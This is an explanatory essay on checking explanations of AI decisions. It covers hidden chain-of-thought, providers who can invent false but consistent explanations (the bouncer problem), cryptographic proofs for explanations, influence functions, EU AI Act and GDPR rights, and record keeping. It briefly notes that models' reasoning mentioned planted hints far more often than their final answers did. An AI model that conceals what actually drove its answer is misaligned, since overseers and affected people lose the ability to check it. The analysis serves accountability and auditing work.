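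Reasoning text is often hidden from users. OpenAI said in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that users of o1, its first reasoning model, would see a model-written summary instead of the original chain of thought, partly for competitive advantage. A user can't resample from a sentence she can't see, and she can't use the summary instead, because the model didn't write it while reasoning. She can still change the prompt and rerun the model, but this only tests causes in the prompt, not in the reasoning. Hiding the reasoning can also hide information missing from the final answer, such as mentions of planted hints, which were far more common in the reasoning of Young's models than in their final answers.

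For an agent, the investigator also needs the websites, files and people it dealt with. Suppose she has a complete record of the library's agent up to the moment it read the email asking for the membership list. She can test its next action by changing the email and running the model again. But if the agent in this rerun writes to a librarian to ask whether the request is genuine, the record contains no reply. She must invent one or stop there, so she can test what caused a single decision but not how the rest of the episode would have gone.

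### The bouncer problem

A provider may have reasons to give a false account of a case that only it can rerun. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare such a provider to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour and, to avoid admitting an offence, gives a different reason.

The person he turns away can check two things. The reason has to be true of her, so he can't blame white shoes if hers are black. It also has to fit the decision, so he can't give a reason for letting her in while keeping her out. Le Merrer and Trédan show that a provider can always meet both conditions and still lie:

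1. Make the decision with a model that uses a forbidden feature, such as age.
2. Find a second model that ignores the forbidden feature but gives the same decision for this person.
3. Explain the second model's decision.

The second step is easy because the second model has to match only one decision. If there are two possible decisions, exactly half of the models that ignore the forbidden feature will match it. In one of their examples, a club turns away people in disguise only if they are 60 or older. It can tell a 62-year-old in disguise that it rejected her because of her disguise, and she has no grounds to object.

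She does if she sees a 49-year-old enter in the same disguise. Le Merrer and Trédan call these two people an incoherent pair. If $x_l$ stands for a person's permitted features and $C(x)$ for the decision, then $x$ and $x'$ are an incoherent pair when

$$x_l = x'_l \quad\text{and}\quad C(x) \neq C(x')$$

Every model that uses the forbidden features produces at least one such pair, and no other model does, so users who compare their cases can in principle expose the lie.

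To find out how hard this is, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on records of 1,000 German bank customers. They treated four features as forbidden: employment, age, being a foreigner, and sex and marital status, which counted as one feature. They gave test customers the forbidden features of other real customers. Changing all four features at once changed the decision in 4.25% of cases, and changing only sex and marital status changed it in 0.27%. They calculate that a tester would have to try 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second, without finding an incoherent pair, to be 99% confident that the model wasn't discriminating. A simpler calculation, which treats every pair as an independent test, gives about 106 and 1,700.

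These numbers are manageable for a campaign group but not for one rejected customer, and a provider can block users who send many queries. The numbers also depend on how much the model uses the forbidden features. The researchers didn't design their networks to discriminate, and a provider whose model relied heavily on age would be easier to catch.

This test is harder to run on language models. A model that samples its responses can accept one person and reject an identical one by chance, so a single incoherent pair proves nothing. The tester has to submit each version many times and compare the rates. The argument also assumes that a reason applies to everyone, so if a disguise explains one rejection, everyone in disguise should be rejected. That doesn't follow when a chatbot says only that the disguise was "one of the main factors".

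Users might instead pool the decisions and explanations they have already received. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, study explanations that claim to describe the model's behaviour near one case. Suppose $g$ is the simple rule given as the explanation, $f$ is the real model and $R$ is the region where the rule is supposed to hold. The explanation's error is the share of cases in that region for which the rule gives the wrong decision:

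$$\Pr\big[g(x') \neq f(x') \,\big|\, x' \in R\big]$$

To test an explanation, users need other people's cases that fall inside the region it covers. If the region covers one case in a million, a pool of 10,000 users has about a 1% chance of containing another such case. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show that the number of cases needed grows as the regions shrink, and that with many input variables the regions are often exponentially small. They conclude that groups of users can't audit such explanations in typical modern settings, and that an auditor needs more access to the model.

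Their result applies to users who only collect cases. Someone who can choose her own inputs can test a prediction directly, as with the bouncer. Honest explanations can also speed up an audit. *XAudit* (2022) reports that explanations substantially reduced the average number of queries in its experiments, but it leaves incorrect explanations to future research.

### Proving that an explanation wasn't invented

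Publishing the model would let anyone check the provider's account, but companies want to keep their models secret. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, use cryptography to get part of the benefit without publication. In their main example, a bank has to explain why it refused a loan:

1. Before it receives any applications, the bank publishes a commitment to its model. This is a short string computed from the weights. It doesn't reveal the weights, but the bank can't later claim that it came from different ones.
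2. When a customer applies, the bank returns a decision, an explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. Such a proof shows that someone carried out a computation correctly without revealing the secret data used in it.
3. The customer's computer checks the proof.

The explanation comes from an older method called LIME. It creates artificial cases $z_i$ near the customer's, gets the model's decision $f(z_i)$ for each, and fits a simple linear formula:

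$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_w \sum_i \pi_i\big(f(z_i) - w^\top z_i\big)^2 + \|w\|_1$$

Here $\pi_i$ gives more importance to cases close to the customer's, and the last term is the penalty that ContextCite also uses. The largest weights are the explanation.

A bank could get a convenient result by choosing which artificial cases to use. To prevent this, the bank commits to one random number in advance and the customer sends another, and the two together determine the cases. The proof shows only that the formula's weights are within a set margin of the best possible ones, which takes less computation than repeating the fitting.

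This blocks the bouncer's trick of inventing a new model for each person, because every explanation has to come from the committed model. It doesn't stop a bank from training that model to produce harmless-looking explanations while making biased decisions. Yadav and colleagues point out that preventing this would require a further proof about how the bank trained the model. A correctly computed explanation may still be poor. LIME's weights summarise the model's behaviour on many artificial cases, so, like the attribution scores discussed earlier, they may not predict the effect of the one change the customer cares about.

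The method is also far from practical for language models. Yadav and colleagues tested it on random forests and on neural networks with two layers of 16 units and fewer than 1,000 weights. For these networks, producing a proof with standard LIME took up to about 1.5 minutes, and checking it took up to 0.12 seconds. Another version took 4.85 minutes. It first finds a nearby case that gets the opposite decision, which comes closer to explaining why the bank refused the loan rather than granting it. A ContextCite explanation with 32 deletions would need proofs for 32 forward passes through a model with billions of weights.

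A simpler use of commitments seems more realistic for now. A provider could commit to its weights and logs when the model produces a response, so that it couldn't quietly replace them before an audit.

### Causes in the training data

Suppose the museum's chatbot did recall the closing time, and someone claims it learned the time from a particular travel blog. That claim is about what would have happened if the developer had trained the model without that blog.

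The real test is to train the model again without the blog and ask the same question. Because training also involves chance, such as the order of the examples, the developer would need several models trained with the blog and several without it. The result could still be misleading, because if a hundred other pages give the same hour, removing the blog changes nothing, as with the leaflet and the web page.

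Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Let $\hat\theta$ be the trained weights, $n$ the number of training examples, and $L(z, \theta)$ the model's error on example $z$. Let $m(\theta)$ be the quantity to explain, such as the log-probability of "5 p.m." The estimated change in $m$ from removing $z$ is

$$\Delta m \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla m(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

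The last term is the direction the weights would move if training no longer had to fit $z$. The Hessian, $H$, measures how sharply the loss on the other examples would rise with such a move. The first gradient, $\nabla m$, converts the move into a change in the response.

The estimate can be close, as it is for a model with a single weight. Suppose training sets the weight to the average of ten examples, each a number, and that average is 5. If the error is half the squared distance between the weight and an example, $H$ is 1. One example is 14, so its gradient is 5 − 14 = −9, and the formula predicts that removing it will change the weight by −0.9. The remaining nine numbers add up to 36 and average 4, so the actual change is −1.

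The estimate is close when training has reached the lowest possible error and removing an example changes the weights only slightly. Training a large neural network usually doesn't reach the lowest possible error. It could also have reached many different sets of weights, and removing an example might lead to another of them.

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) compared the estimates with actual retraining on small image classifiers and found good agreement. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied an approximate version to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. It tested the approximation's accuracy on much smaller models, and against a modified form of training rather than actually removing examples and retraining. Nobody retrained the large models without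 the examples the method had picked out.

Retraining a commercial model several times to explain one response isn't realistic. A developer could instead train the finished model a little more on the blog and see whether the response becomes more likely. This takes little compute, but it tests the effect of additional training on the blog rather than the effect of leaving the blog out of the original training data.

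Outsiders usually can't do either, because they have neither the weights nor the training data. The developers of OLMo, the small model mentioned earlier, have published both, so anyone can check a claim that OLMo learned something from a particular page by searching its training data. If the page is missing, the claim is false, but finding the page shows only that it could be the source.

### What the law requires for one decision

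Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation only for decisions involving certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must also consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

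The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed many of its rules. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended provision on dates, gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and doesn't list Article 86 among the exceptions, so the right already applies. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a compliance briefing, gives the same date for the provisions that weren't postponed. But the section of the Act that classifies systems as high-risk won't apply to the systems covered by Article 86 until 2 December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can successfully use the right before then.

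An older right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, and covers significant decisions that a computer makes alone. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) interpreted it in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment found her creditworthiness insufficient. When she asked the firm behind the assessment how it had scored her, it said that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data. Yet the information she received suggested that her credit standing was very good.

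That explanation doesn't fit the decision, so CK had grounds to doubt it without any access to the model. A more careful firm could have invented one that did.

The Austrian court asked whether CK had a right to enough information to check that the explanation was accurate. It said the right to an explanation would otherwise be meaningless, because companies could supply false information. Its expert proposed giving her the data used, the formula, the value assigned to each factor and the intervals within which different data get the same value. The firm would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify this information.

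The Court of Justice held that the person has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied", in a form she can understand. An invented reason therefore doesn't satisfy the law, however plausible it is. Handing over an algorithm isn't a sufficiently intelligible explanation either, according to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The Court suggests that it could be appropriate to tell her how far a change in her personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it has to give that information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much she may see.

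In the summary *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the lawyer Helbing says that the explanation should let the person verify that the data are accurate and that the company processed them lawfully. CK could therefore discover that the company had the wrong date of birth for her, but she wouldn't learn from this whether her date of birth had affected the score.

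The Court's suggestion would help more. One run of the scoring system could refute a counterfactual such as "You would have passed if you had lived at your address for two more years", whereas "We gave your data equal weight" is much harder to test. But CK can't run the system herself, so she would still need a court, an authority or an expert to do it.

The explanation owed under Article 86 may be even harder to check, because "the main elements of the decision" needn't include a counterfactual. Technical evidence might not be enough to check it either. In Mahale's GPT-2 study, 39.5% of pairs of analyses disagreed even when only two statements could be given to an affected person.

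### What records to keep

Most of what an investigator needs is small. The table gives rough sizes for a response with a context of 10,000 tokens, from a model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers:

| Record | Size |
|---|---|
| Context and reasoning text, as token numbers | 40 KB |
| Model version, sampling settings and random seed | less than 1 KB |
| Weights, once per model version | 140 GB |
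| Residual-stream activations at every layer | 13 GB |

The provider can recompute the activations from the weights and the context, so it doesn't need to store them. A billion contexts of this size would take up about 40 terabytes, which is little for a large company. Keeping old models runnable probably costs more, since they may depend on particular software and hardware. Records of agents' work are also more expensive to keep, because some transcripts run to millions of tokens and the provider would have to save copies of the files and web pages the agents used.

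The loss of privacy is harder to reduce. A full context contains whatever the user typed, which may include details of their health or finances, and an agent's records can contain other people's emails. The GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances, but erasing a conversation destroys the evidence about why the model responded as it did. Checking one person's explanation can also require data about others, as with the list of scores that the Austrian expert wanted. Letting only a court or an authority see such data limits the exposure, but then the person has to rely on the court or authority to check the explanation.

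The provider objects to sharing weights, system prompts and hidden reasoning mainly because it wants to keep them secret. It could instead publish a cryptographic commitment to each record and show the contents only to an auditor. This would prove that nobody had altered the record since the commitment was published, but not that the record was complete. If the software had failed to log the museum's web page, the incomplete record would still match its commitment.

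Records also have to last as long as disputes do. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, and requires providers and the organisations using the systems to store those logs for at least six months. For the systems covered by Article 86, which grants the right to an explanation, these duties were postponed to December 2027, so the right began to apply before the duty to keep logs. Six months may also be too short. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, but the Court of Justice did not explain what she was entitled to until February 2025. A provider could limit the harm to privacy by deleting most records after a few months, but once someone contests a decision, it would have to keep the record of that decision and the model version that produced it.
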